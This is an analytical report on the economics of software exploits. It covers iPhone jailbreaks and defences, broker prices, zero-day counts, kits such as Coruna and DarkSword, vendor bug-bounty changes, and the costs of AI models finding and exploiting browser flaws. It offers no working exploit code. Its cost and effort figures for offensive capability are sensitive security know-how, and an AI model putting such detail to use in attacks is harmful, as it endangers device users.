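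On 16 October 2026, Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro at the Hexacon conference in Paris, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026). The jailbreak bypassed MIE and survived a restart. A week later, Calif broke into Apple's new iPhone Duo on the day it went on sale. On 26 October Apple released iOS 27.2, which fixed most of the flaws involved and credited Calif with finding them.

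Apple claims that MIE makes attacks more expensive, and Calif's work is compatible with that. Calif's team finished the Mac exploit six days after finding the flaws, but had spent years learning how to do this. A Mac kernel exploit is also only one of the links that a remote attack on a phone would need. Calif has not published what the iPhone jailbreak cost. Still, new chains proved possible within about a year, even though Apple had failed to rebuild old ones.

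Calif's next claim is less certain and concerns *Lockdown Mode*, an optional iPhone setting for the few people whom spyware customers are likely to target. It blocks most message attachments and turns off some complex web features, which leaves attackers fewer ways in. *Kilit Modu Açık iPhone 18 Pro Jailbreak Edildi*, an article on the Turkish site Tamindir, reports that in March 2026 Apple said it did not know of any successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in this mode, and that Amnesty International's security laboratory said the same.

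On 3 November 2026, Calif posted a video that appeared to show a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. In the video, the user accepted a malicious PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's short-range file transfer, and the jailbreak remained after the user updated the phone to iOS 27.2. According to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, Calif had released no technical details by 8 November, and Apple had not responded. Because the update came after the jailbreak, the video does not settle whether the same attack would work on a phone that had iOS 27.2 from the start. Videos are easy to fake, although Apple's acknowledgement of Calif's earlier findings makes a fake less likely.

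If the video is genuine, it shows that Lockdown Mode does not stop every attack, which Apple has never promised it would. It does not show that spyware can silently infect a phone in that mode from a distance, because AirDrop works over about ten metres and this user had to accept the file.

### How much work an exploit takes

Individual demonstrations cannot show how much work an exploit typically takes. The best-known measurement is RAND's 2017 study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, which used a private research group's data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. After finding a flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit. Almost a third of the exploits were finished within a week, and only about a tenth took more than 90 days.

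The vulnerabilities lasted about seven years on average, but a quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The study found no feature that reliably predicted a vulnerability's lifespan, so a buyer could not tell in advance which exploits would last long enough to justify a high price.

The data behind these figures end two years before Apple introduced pointer authentication, and they cover one skilled group's exploits for many kinds of software. They also leave out the time spent looking for flaws and on failed attempts. On the most hardened targets, most of the extra work may go into finding a flaw that is still usable, so a study that measured only the time from flaw to exploit could miss much of what MIE is meant to do. Calif, for instance, took six days, which is less than RAND's median, even though MIE was in place.

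Google measures attackers' effort more directly by paying people to attack its own defences. Since 2020 it has run a contest for exploits against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on its servers. Contestants attack a machine that Google has set up and prove they broke in by reading a secret text that only an intruder could see. Google raised the top reward from about $50,000 in 2021 to about $133,000 in August 2022. It also set up machines with experimental defences and paid extra for exploits that got past them.

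In June 2023 Google published what it had learned from 42 of these kernel exploits and reported total payments of $1.8 million. Over the previous year, 60 per cent of the submissions had attacked io_uring, a component that speeds up reading and writing data, and Google had paid about $1 million for them. Every submission that bypassed the experimental defences had also used io_uring. Google responded by disabling the component on its own servers and restricting it on Android and ChromeOS.

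The experimental defences did not stop contestants, but they limited successful attacks to one component, which Google could then close. Such direct evidence of how a defence changed attackers' choices is rare, and a price list would not have provided it.

In October 2023 Google started a similar contest for V8, with $10,000 for a working exploit. The rules allow exploits for known flaws if the contest's version of Chrome still has them.

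Contests like these come close to Schechter's idea of a standing offer, because the task, the reward and the version under attack are all public. The payments have the same weaknesses as his bounds, since a contestant may want publicity more than money, or may already have a flaw from another project.

### Prices and the dates of major defences

If hardening raises prices, offers should go up after a major defence comes out. The table compares Apple's main steps with the broker offers described earlier.

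| Defence | Released | Top iPhone offers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer authentication | September 2018 | Zerodium: $1.5M to $2M in January 2019 |
| Separate memory areas in the kernel (iOS 15) | September 2021 | Zerodium: still $2M |
| Lockdown Mode (iOS 16) | September 2022 | Zerodium: still $2M |
| Separate memory areas in applications (iOS 17) | September 2023 | Crowdfense: $7M in April 2024, up from $3M in 2019 |
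| MIE | September 2025 | Crowdfense: still $7M in April 2026 |

The first row fits the theory well, since Zerodium raised its offer four months after pointer authentication appeared. But Apple releases a new iPhone system every September, usually with some security improvement, so a price rise on a random date has a one-in-three chance of falling within four months after a release. Zerodium had also tripled its offer between November 2015 and September 2016, before any defence in the table existed. It then had a surplus of iPhone exploits in May 2020, about twenty months after pointer authentication appeared.

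Crowdfense raised its prices in 2024, after three of these defences had appeared, but its previous known price list was five years old. Any of the three could have caused the increase, as could a change in demand. Operation Zero offered $20 million in the month iOS 17 was released, and later cut the offer to $2.5 million, although there was no public sign that phones had become easier to attack.

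In the last row, Crowdfense's top offer had not changed seven months after the release of MIE, which Apple calls the most significant upgrade to memory safety in the history of consumer operating systems. Perhaps the $7 million offer was already well above the cost of a chain, or the broker had not revised its page. Customers also may not have needed to beat MIE yet, because most of the people they wanted to spy on were still carrying older phones.

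The comparison covers only three price increases and two or three brokers, too few to show whether defences raise prices. A better test would compare the prices, on the same day, of a chain that works on an iPhone 17 and an otherwise identical chain that works only on an iPhone 16. Changes in demand for iPhone spyware would affect both prices, so the gap would better reflect what MIE adds to the cost, although buyers would also pay more for access to the newest phones. The price lists described earlier don't give separate prices for the two models.

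### Attackers who go round

Hardening gives attackers a reason to look for easier targets. Google's counts of zero-days that attackers are known to have used are the best evidence of which targets they turn to. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023.

| Target in 2025 | Zero-days | Share of the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Business software and equipment | 43 | 48% |
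| – of which security and networking products | 21 | 23% |
| Products for individual users | 47 | 52% |
| – of which operating systems | 39 | 43% |
| – of which browsers | fewer than 10 | less than 10% |

Fifteen of the operating-system flaws were in phones. The business share reached a record, while browsers fell to a historic low after dominating the counts in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues see the decline as a sign that browser hardening works, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding, which would reduce the number of flaws detected.

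The counts also change as Google learns of more cases. *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, repeats Google's first count for 2024, which Google has since raised to 78. It also gives 98 for 2023, which Google now puts at 100. Small differences between years mean little, particularly since the latest year's count is the least complete.

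Longer exploit chains also raise the number of zero-days counted, because each chain uses more vulnerabilities. Google counted 9 phone zero-days in 2024 and 15 in 2025, but those 15 could be five attacks that used three vulnerabilities each or fifteen that used one. Charrier and colleagues give longer chains as one reason for the rise, and say that investigators also recovered more complete chains than before. So a successful defence can increase Google's count, just as it can leave the price of an exploit unchanged.

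Some attackers need only one flaw because they target a part of the phone that the maker has not hardened. Samsung phones had an image-reading library with no sandbox of its own, no pointer authentication and weak memory protection. With a single flaw in this library, an attacker could send a malicious picture over WhatsApp and gain access to every photo and video on the phone, though the target had to tap on the picture first if the sender was unknown. Google hasn't confirmed that attackers used this flaw before Samsung patched it, but it knows of two other zero-days that attackers could exploit under the same conditions. The flaw did not give attackers full control of the phone, but access to the photos and videos may be enough for a spy.

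Other attackers avoid memory corruption altogether. Memory-safety flaws accounted for only about 35 per cent of the zero-days that Google counted in 2025, and memory tagging is not designed to stop the rest. In business equipment, attackers often exploit a faulty login check, or a failure to check input that lets them run their own commands. Such exploits tend to be reliable and do not require the difficult work of manipulating memory. Design mistakes are even harder for a maker to detect, because the software is doing what its designers intended.

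Attackers do not need a new flaw for every step. Late in 2025 Google obtained an exploit chain that used three flaws in a SonicWall remote-access device, which lets employees connect to their company's network. SonicWall had already patched two of the flaws, one of them without announcing it. Only the last, which gave the attackers full control, was a zero-day. Intruders are also harder to notice on firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of a network, because these devices seldom run the monitoring software that companies put on their computers.

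Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 were in edge equipment and security products. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for a firewall exploit, one-seventieth of its offer for a zero-click iPhone chain. An intruder will use whichever route is open, so an organisation with hardened phones is not seventy times safer than its firewall makes it.

### Coruna and DarkSword

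The cheapest way around a phone's defences is to attack people who have not updated. In early 2026 Google identified an exploit kit called Coruna, with 23 exploits in five full chains for iPhones running iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1. According to the news site The Hacker News, Google had first seen parts of it in early 2025 in the hands of a surveillance company's customer. In July 2025 a suspected Russian espionage group was using the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites, but only against certain iPhone users in one area. By December it had reached criminals operating from China, who used fake financial websites to attack any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone and steal cryptocurrency.

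Apple had patched the browser flaw in January 2024, almost two years before these criminals exploited it. An exploit once valuable enough for a government could still be used for mass theft because so many people had not installed the patch. The mobile security company iVerify called this the first known mass exploitation of iPhones. Three months before the criminals appeared, Apple had written that there had never been a successful widespread malware attack on the iPhone.

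Nobody has established how Coruna changed hands. TechCrunch cited two former L3Harris employees who believed that the company's Trenchant unit had probably developed the kit. Peter Williams had sold eight Trenchant exploits to the broker Operation Zero, so the kit may have passed through him or the broker, but this is a guess. Two of Coruna's exploits used the same flaws as an earlier spying campaign against iPhones in Russia. Kaspersky, which had uncovered that campaign, found no evidence of shared code and said that anyone with enough skill could have worked from public accounts of the flaws.

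DarkSword, which researchers disclosed within a month of Coruna, worked on newer phones, those running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. According to The Hacker News, a group that targeted people in Saudi Arabia, the customers of a Turkish surveillance company and the Russian group that had used Coruna all had it by the end of 2025. Three of the six flaws it exploited were zero-days when attackers first used them. The kit copied a phone's messages, passwords, photos and location history within minutes, then removed its traces.

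The Russian group's version of DarkSword had no disguise. Analysts at the security company Lookout concluded that the group either lacked good engineers or did not care about discovery. Somebody else had done the expensive work, and the group only had to put the result on a website, so the price of an iPhone chain does not show that only the most capable states can use one. iVerify estimated that the two kits together probably affected hundreds of millions of phones that lacked the latest patches.

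### The campaign of autumn 2026

Sekoia's *Poisoned Source* (2026), published on 4 November, describes the next case, a *watering-hole* attack, in which attackers plant code on websites that their targets are likely to visit. The attackers hacked the sites of a Ukrainian gas producer, an American chemical industry association and a Bulgarian military-related organisation, among others, and copied further sites, including that of a London hotel popular with official delegations. For a week from 27 August they also controlled the code of Plerdy, a Ukrainian service that thousands of websites use to measure their traffic.

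Sekoia attributes the campaign with moderate to high confidence to APT29, a group that is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service according to most analysts. Visitors did not have to click on anything. The attackers' code checked the phone and its browser, and their server sent a matching exploit chain. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* (2026) gives the contents of the three chains:

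- for iOS 16.7, two flaws, which gave the attackers the browser's cookies and so perhaps access to accounts in which the user was logged in;
- for iOS 18.5, a chain built on DarkSword with five flaws, which gave them almost everything on the phone;
- for Android phones with Chrome versions 139 to 145, except 143, two flaws, which gave them cookies, saved logins and Wi-Fi passwords.

Much of this was reused from earlier attacks. The iOS 16.7 chain shared one flaw with DarkSword. The Android chain paired a newer Chrome flaw with a flaw in Qualcomm's graphics software that Google had already seen in an earlier attack. The attackers could keep the part of an old chain that still worked and replace the part that didn't, because many phones lacked the patch for either flaw. Qualcomm's fix had been in Android's security bulletin for a year when the campaign began.

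Sekoia says that all the flaws had patches before the campaign started and that up-to-date phones were safe. It concluded that ready-made n-day chains reduce the cost and skill that an advanced attack on a phone requires, and it expects more of them. anoni.net questions one detail, because it could not find one of the two iOS 16.7 flaws in Apple's patch notes for that older system. Apple fixed the other in May 2024, and that fix alone may have broken the chain, but nobody has confirmed this.

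### Whose risk the price describes

An advertised price of $7 million is for a new exploit chain against a fully updated phone, usually with the newest defences. Attacks on older phones are sold in a different market. To illustrate with invented figures, a government that pays $7 million for a chain and uses it on ten people spends $700,000 on each. A criminal group that buys an old kit for $200,000 and infects 100,000 phones spends $2 on each, so it can profit from victims whom no government would pay to watch. A new defence that doubled the price of the chain might not change the price of the old kit.

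Hardening and quick patching might even lower the price of old exploits by increasing their supply. Once a software maker patches an exploit chain, the chain's owner can no longer sell it as a zero-day but can still earn something by selling it to less demanding buyers. The chain remains dangerous to anyone who hasn't updated. Coruna seems to have followed this path, although outsiders don't know what any of its users paid.

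Hardening still protects people when it pushes attackers toward older phones, because those attackers leave updated phones alone and most people can install an update for free. Coruna did not work on the current version of iOS, and it did not try to attack phones in Lockdown Mode. Making older phones relatively more attractive to attackers is not reason enough for a maker to leave new ones unprotected. The fall in detected browser attacks suggests that hardening has also made Chrome and Safari users safer.

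The total gain from hardening depends on whether attackers give up or move to other targets. Google's yearly count of detected zero-days has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years while the share in business equipment has grown, which looks more like moving than giving up. Someone with a fully updated phone can still be exposed through medical records on a hospital's network or messages on other people's phones. But the count can't measure how many attacks never took place because they were too expensive.

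Not everyone can move to the safer group, either. MIE needs a recent chip, and Apple's list of hardware protections by chip generation shows that a software update cannot add protections that the hardware lacks. The A12, which brought pointer authentication to the iPhone, also has a flaw in its start-up code that Apple cannot patch, as Mendes (2026) reported in *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*. The iPhone XS, which has an A12, cannot run anything newer than iOS 18. On 28 September 2026, Apple patched a flaw that attackers may already have used against selected people. It warned that the flaw affected every version before iOS 27, but iPhone XS owners had to wait another four weeks for a fix.

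## Why software makers raise and cut their bounties

Software makers publish their bounty terms, date the changes and often explain them, which brokers seldom do. The figures still need careful interpretation, because a single buyer sets them to steer researchers. A maker may raise a bounty because its product has become harder to attack, it worries more about a certain kind of attack, or it has more money to spend. It may cut one for the opposite reasons, or because it no longer needs the help.

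Google was already steering researchers in 2012, when a Chromium Blog post challenged them to find a serious flaw in libjpeg, an image library that had gone well over a decade without one. Google's payments also depend more on what it learns than on the researcher's effort. Under its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* as of March 2025, a flaw that Google would have fixed anyway was unlikely to earn a reward. According to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, Google also pays nothing for a flaw that its own fuzzers (programs that feed software unusual inputs to make it fail) find within 48 hours of the report. Google therefore pays for fewer outside discoveries as its own testing improves, even if they were hard to make.

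Hardening can lower some awards and raise others. After adding MiraclePtr to Chrome, Google stopped paying for flaws that MiraclePtr makes harmless. In 2024 it raised the award for bypassing MiraclePtr from $100,115 to $250,128, SecurityWeek reported. Mozilla has moved security-critical code in its Firefox browser into processes with fewer privileges. According to its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), it therefore reserves its highest sandbox-escape awards for attacks that take over the main process. Researchers now earn less for breaking into a less privileged process.

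The table shows the main changes that Apple and Google made between October 2025 and October 2026.

| Date | Award | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Apple: zero-click chain | $1M | $2M |
| | Apple: one-click chain | $250,000 | $1M |
| | Apple: attack by radio from nearby | $250,000 | $1M |
| | Apple: attack on a locked device in hand | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Late 2025 | Apple: full bypass of Mac privacy permissions | $30,500 | $5,000 |
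| | Apple: Mac sandbox escape | about $10,000 | $5,000 |
| April 2026 | Google: zero-click attack on Pixel security chip, with persistence | $1M | $1.5M |
| | Google: the same without persistence | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| | Google: basic report of a Chrome memory flaw | up to $7,000 | $500 |
| October 2026 | Google: basic report of a Chrome memory flaw | $500 | $2,000 |

The $7,000 figure is the March 2025 maximum for a flaw in the renderer, the sandboxed process that draws web pages. The later Chrome figures are base amounts that Google multiplies for more serious flaws, so the comparison is approximate.

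### Apple's increases

Apple said that its recent defences, including Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), had made working exploits "much more challenging and time-consuming" to develop, and that it wanted to encourage advanced research despite the difficulty. This is the clearest case of a maker linking a higher award to attacks becoming harder.

Difficulty does not explain the sizes of the increases, though. Apple doubled the award for a zero-click chain and quadrupled the one for a one-click chain, but gave no evidence that the difficulty of one-click attacks had grown twice as fast as that of zero-click attacks. It described its priorities instead, saying that one-click attacks through the browser remain a critical way in for mercenary spyware, and that it was raising awards for remote attacks while lowering those for attacks rarely seen in the real world.

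Apple made an exception to its own principle by raising the award for radio attacks from nearby to $1 million, even though it had never seen a real zero-click attack of that kind. It wanted researchers to test its new modems and wireless chip, and it wanted to protect users against even the most sophisticated threats. Competition may also have been a reason, although Apple did not mention it. Crowdfense was offering up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit chain, and Apple's bonuses for beating Lockdown Mode or finding flaws in test versions of its software bring its maximum above $5 million.

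Apple changed the terms of its bounties along with the sums. It pays its top awards only for attacks on its latest hardware and software, which in late 2025 meant phones with MIE, so the $2 million award requires a harder attack than the old $1 million award did. Apple also introduced Target Flags, markers in its operating systems that an exploit can capture only by gaining a certain level of control. Apple can check a captured flag automatically and pay before it has fixed the flaw, which makes the same award worth more to a researcher who would otherwise have waited for the fix.

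### Apple's cuts for the Mac

Within weeks Apple had cut several awards for the Mac. Csaba Fitzl, a Mac security researcher at the company Iru, drew attention to the cuts, and Saleem's *Does Apple Hate Macs?* lists them. The largest cut, 83 per cent, was to the award for bypassing the system that asks for the owner's consent before an application can read personal data. A researcher who gains access to protected data such as photos without capturing a Target Flag now earns $1,000.

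Saleem thought the cuts would leave Macs more vulnerable at a time when attacks on them were increasing, and reported no explanation from Apple. In its October announcement, Apple had said that awards for less common attacks would fall and that it preferred complete chains to single exploits. This partly explains the cuts and suggests that Mac flaws had become a lower priority. They may also have become cheap to find, but Apple has not published figures that would show this.

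Apple had not lost interest in the Mac altogether, since in October it had raised the award for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, which screens applications that Mac users install, to $100,000. Someone who followed only the consent awards would conclude that Macs had become much easier to break, the opposite of what the Gatekeeper award would suggest.

### Google's changes in April 2026

On 30 April 2026 Google raised its top awards for attacks on the Titan M2, the security chip in its Pixel phones, by half. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* reports that Google told researchers it was concentrating on the greatest risks to users and on flaws that AI tools still find hard to detect. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) also quotes Google as saying that it kept changing its products to make full chains harder to achieve. Google's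 explanation therefore supports reading the increase both as a sign of a harder target and as a sign of Google's priorities. Google cut some other Android awards at the same time, and gave flaws in the Linux kernel a lower priority unless researchers could prove that they worked against Android or Google's devices.

Google cut the base award for memory flaws in Chrome to $500. Researchers noticed that some awards had fallen to a tenth of their previous size, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Google also dropped the bonuses it had introduced in 2025 for researchers who showed they could run their own code in the renderer. Google said AI had made such demonstrations "almost routine", according to Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026).

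In July, Google (2026) said it had changed the Chrome programme because by March it had received more reports of Chrome flaws than in the whole of 2025. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (2026) adds that the aim was to steer researchers towards flaws that Google's own AI tools don't already catch. In May alone, these tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before release. If Chrome had become harder to attack, Google would have had a reason to raise these awards. Neither a shortage of money nor a loss of interest in Chrome fits well, because Google kept its bonus of up to $250,000 for a full Chrome chain and expected its total payouts to rise in 2026.

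Google's explanation thus supports two readings, that it was receiving too many reports and that reports duplicated its own work. Besides complaining of false reports, Google no longer needed long explanations of genuine flaws, because its tools could now write them. It asked for short reports with proof that the flaw exists.

The lower rates soon appeared in actual payments. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the notes for a September Chrome release, lists a $2,500 award for a critical use-after-free flaw in WebGL, the browser's 3D graphics component. A year earlier, Google had paid $43,000 for a critical use-after-free flaw in another component, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Chrome Vulnerability Earns Researcher $43,000*. The flaws differed, and the quality of the reports may have too, but those differences probably don't explain all of a seventeenfold gap. Google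 itself reported three of the five critical flaws fixed in the September release.

A simple calculation shows how cheaper discovery can lead to a lower award. Let c be what a researcher spends, on average, to find one flaw and p the chance that the report earns an award. The researcher breaks even at an award of:

W = c / p

With invented figures, W is $5,000 if c is $3,000 and p is 60 per cent. If AI tools cut c to $150, while other people's reports and Google's own finds halve p to 30 per cent, W falls to $500. Google could then cut the award by 90 per cent and the search would still be worthwhile.

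The price would then be following a real fall in cost, as Schechter's theory predicts. But the fall is in the cost of finding one flaw, which is only the start of a full chain, so the cut is weak evidence of what a complete attack on Chrome costs.

### The partial reversal in October 2026

On 13 October Google quadrupled the Chrome base award to $2,000 and applied the new rates to reports that it had received since 30 April and not yet judged. This reversed only part of its earlier cuts (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*). A researcher who shows that a web page can control what Chrome writes to memory in its browser, network or graphics process can now earn up to $20,000. Under the March 2025 rules, the maximum was $70,000 to $90,000, depending on the process.

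Google cut Chrome's base award by a factor of about fourteen in the year to April 2026, then quadrupled it in under six months. Nobody has suggested that Chrome became that much easier and then harder to attack, and a more likely explanation for the increase is that Google decided it had cut too far. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) quotes Google's aim of improving its own testing by learning which vulnerabilities are the most severe and the hardest to find. Google needs outside researchers to keep looking for these, and an award of $500 may have sent some of the best elsewhere.

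The other changes fit this aim. Google brought back a $2,000 bonus for researchers who contribute new kinds of fuzzer, which can keep finding flaws after the researcher has moved on. It also introduced awards of up to $20,000 for sandbox escapes that do not rely on memory errors. OKdiario's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026) points out that Google has not said how many reports it judged under the April rules, so it is unclear whether researchers had left.

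### Caps and suspensions

A lower award discourages people who spend money looking for flaws. It has less effect on someone who asks a chatbot for a list of flaws and sends it in unread, because even a small chance of $500 is worth a few minutes. The maker has to pay somebody to check each report. If a check costs $100 and one report in twenty is valid, the maker spends $2,000 on checking for every valid report, before any award. These figures are invented, but the cost of checking explains why some makers limited the number of reports instead of cutting awards.

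In August 2026, Apple capped the number of open bug reports each researcher can have, after amateurs using AI had sent it many poor reports, some about flaws that did not exist. Researchers can ask for a higher limit, and Apple did not pause the programme (MacRumors, *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop*, 2026, based on Financial Times reporting).

The cap also blocked some apparently serious reports. The security start-up Bynario said it had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks, and that it had an exploit that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. It could not report the exploit because it had reached its limit after five reports that year. Apple has since contacted the company and is reviewing its findings.

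In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty. They had received seven AI-generated submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said the decision was meant to reduce the noise. The Internet Bug Bounty programme also paused new submissions, citing the number of reports from AI-assisted research.

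On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products, and said that the vast majority of automated submissions were not valid. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026) notes that Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and handles reports it received before that date. TechRadar expected the pause to last until the end of the year (*Google benches open source bug bounty program*, 2026), but Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of 2027. Intel has also suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw. Tom's Hardware reports that experts suspect AI-generated reports were the cause, but Intel has not confirmed this.

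AI had made it easy to write a report to curl or Google's open-source programme, whether or not there was a flaw. The suspensions are therefore not evidence that the software became easier or harder to attack. Google, however, cut Chrome awards partly because its own tools were finding the same genuine flaws as outside researchers.

### Awards that nobody claims

Apple has paid for Gatekeeper bypasses since 2020, but by October 2025 nobody had sent it a complete bypass that needed no action by the user. Nobody had demonstrated broad unauthorised access to iCloud, its online storage service, either. Apple raised the Gatekeeper award to $100,000 and the iCloud award to $1 million, much as Schechter's reward would have risen.

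Five years without a claim is some evidence that Gatekeeper is hard to bypass silently. It doesn't show how much a bypass would cost, because Apple didn't state the old award in its announcement. Someone with a silent bypass might also have sold it to a broker, and Google acknowledges in Chromium's FAQ that brokers may pay more than it does.

Google has probably had a similar experience with its phone chip, the Titan M2. In 2025 it offered $500,000 or $1 million for a zero-click attack on the chip. Its largest award that year, across all its programmes, was $250,000, according to OKdiario, so nobody collected either sum. When Google raised those awards in 2026, it may have been responding to a lack of takers as well as to stronger defences, and a larger sum might attract researchers who had not thought the attempt worthwhile.

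A cap on reports weakens the evidence further. Bynario had an exploit but could not submit it, so for a time an award could have gone unclaimed even though somebody was ready to claim it. In April 2026 Google also limited the number of full-chain Chrome bonuses to four, and by 16 October it had awarded them all. If nobody wins one in the following months, it will be because none are left.

The four claimed awards are more informative than any of the unclaimed ones. Google paid $250,000 for a chain that worked from a web page and $200,000 for one that needed MojoJS, a setting researchers use to simulate an attacker who has already taken over the renderer. Within six months, researchers had handed over four exploits for at most $250,000 each, and an AI-assisted chain has won the full $250,000. Crowdfense was offering up to $1.5 million, six times as much, for a full chain against desktop Chrome.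 OKdiario does not report how many of the four needed MojoJS, so $250,000 is a firm upper bound for a complete Chrome attack only for those that worked from a web page.

### Total payouts

Google paid researchers $17.1 million in 2025, a record and over 40 per cent more than in 2024. The increase might mean that Google's products had more flaws, that flaws had become harder to find, or that Google had paid for more kinds of research. The details OKdiario gives rule out the simplest explanations.

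| Year | Total paid | Researchers paid | Average per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6.5M | 461 | $14,100 |
| 2024 | $11.8M | 660 | $17,900 |
| 2025 | $17.1M | 747 | $22,900 |

Between 2019 and 2025 the number of researchers and the average payment per researcher both rose by 62 per cent, so they contributed equally to the growth in total payments. The average may have risen because awards increased or because each researcher reported more flaws, and the totals do not show how much each contributed.

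Google's choices also affect how much it pays in bounties. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes a new bounty programme for AI products and four invitation-only hacking events that together paid about $2.9 million, or 17 per cent of the year's total. A June event on cloud services drew 130 reports and paid $1.6 million, while one in Las Vegas two months later drew 77 reports and paid $380,000. If Google had held another cloud event instead of the one in Las Vegas, its total might have been more than a million dollars higher without any change in its products.

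Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since it opened its programme to the public in 2020, an average of less than $44,000 each. It mentions several awards of $500,000 but none of $1 million, the most it offered in those years. This suggests that few researchers, if any, had earned the top award.

Google could pay out the higher total it forecasts for 2026 even with much lower awards. If Chrome reports kept arriving at the pace of early 2026, there would be at least four times as many as in 2025. If the same share earned an award, Google could cut the average award by three-quarters and still spend as much on Chrome as it did in 2025.

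## AI systems and the falling cost of making exploits

Google cut its Chrome awards in April 2026 partly because AI tools had made flaws cheap to find. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write a working exploit and, for a full chain, make several exploits work together reliably. AI has made each of these steps cheaper, but by different amounts, and published costs often leave out failed attempts or human labor.

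### Finding a flaw

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of possible vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. One of them, which became known as the "$20,000 bug", was an old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* points out that the nickname misstates the cost, because Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of the model, which also produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means between 24 and 48, the average computing cost per finding was at most $417 to $833.

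The run that found the famous flaw cost less than $50. As Anthropic acknowledged, that figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could tell beforehand which run would succeed. An attacker looking for that flaw would also have had to pay for the failed runs.

The campaign total covers failed runs but not the people who check the results. The paper on *bugonomics*, its word for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws, sets out what a full account would include. Two of its three authors work for Bynario, the security start-up that ran into Apple's cap on reports, and the third works for Vanta, which sells security compliance software. Let G be the cost of generating reports, V the cost of checking them, N the number of reports and π the share that turn out to be real vulnerabilities. Then:

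cost per confirmed vulnerability = (G + V) / (N × π)

The best public data for this formula come from Firefox. Over two weeks in early 2026, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, searched nearly 6,000 files of the browser's code, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, so π was 19.6 per cent. Anthropic did not publish G or V, so the paper assumes plausible values: $5,000 to $20,000 for the search, and half an hour to two hours for an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour to check each report. Checking would then cost $5,600 to $56,000, and each confirmed vulnerability about $480 to $3,450. At the upper end, most of the cost is human checking, which a cheaper model does not reduce.

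### Writing a working exploit

Anthropic also asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the Firefox flaws. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits, or about $2,000 each. Both worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's defences, and Firefox's other protections would have stopped them. Anthropic wrote that Claude was not yet writing full exploit chains.

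Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench, a test that gives models 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and scores how far each attempt gets. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos Preview reached the top level, running code of its choice, on 21 of the flaws with occasional human hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two. The hints made little difference to Mythos's average score, which was 9.90 out of 16 with them and 9.55 without.

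The whole Mythos test cost about $36,428 and the GPT-5.5 test about $3,075, which works out to about $1,700 and $1,500 for each flaw the model fully exploited. These estimates are rough because the GPT-5.5 cost comes from a run without hints and GPT-5.5 had only two successes. The two figures are close even though Mythos solved ten times as many problems. A low cost per success may only mean that a model succeeded on the easy cases, so it has to be read together with the success rate.

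Seunghyun Lee, a co-author of the benchmark who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, read the Mythos transcripts and judged the model a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. It reproduced one flaw that he said human researchers had failed to exploit for over a year. David Brumley, another of the benchmark's developers, works at Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* reports his estimate that Google might pay up to $10,000 for an exploit of this type if nobody had published one before. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the researchers free use of their models.

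Trials of this kind give the model a flaw that has already been found. The bugonomics paper objects that this removes most of the search, and that the test does not show what it would cost to find the same flaw unaided. The objection also applies to SEC-bench, a benchmark in which models must prove that a known flaw exists but need not write a full exploit. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* lists the cost of each attempt beside the bounty Google had paid for the flaw. For eight V8 flaws that GPT-5.4 failed to reproduce, the attempts cost between $6 and $29 each, about $14 on average. The bounties were $7,000 for seven of the flaws and $5,250 for the other. At $14 an attempt, somebody could fail 499 times for each $7,000 award and still break even. With the $500 base award that Google introduced in April 2026, the limit would be about 35 attempts. An award can therefore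 be worth pursuing even with a very low success rate, which helps to explain why software makers received so many reports.

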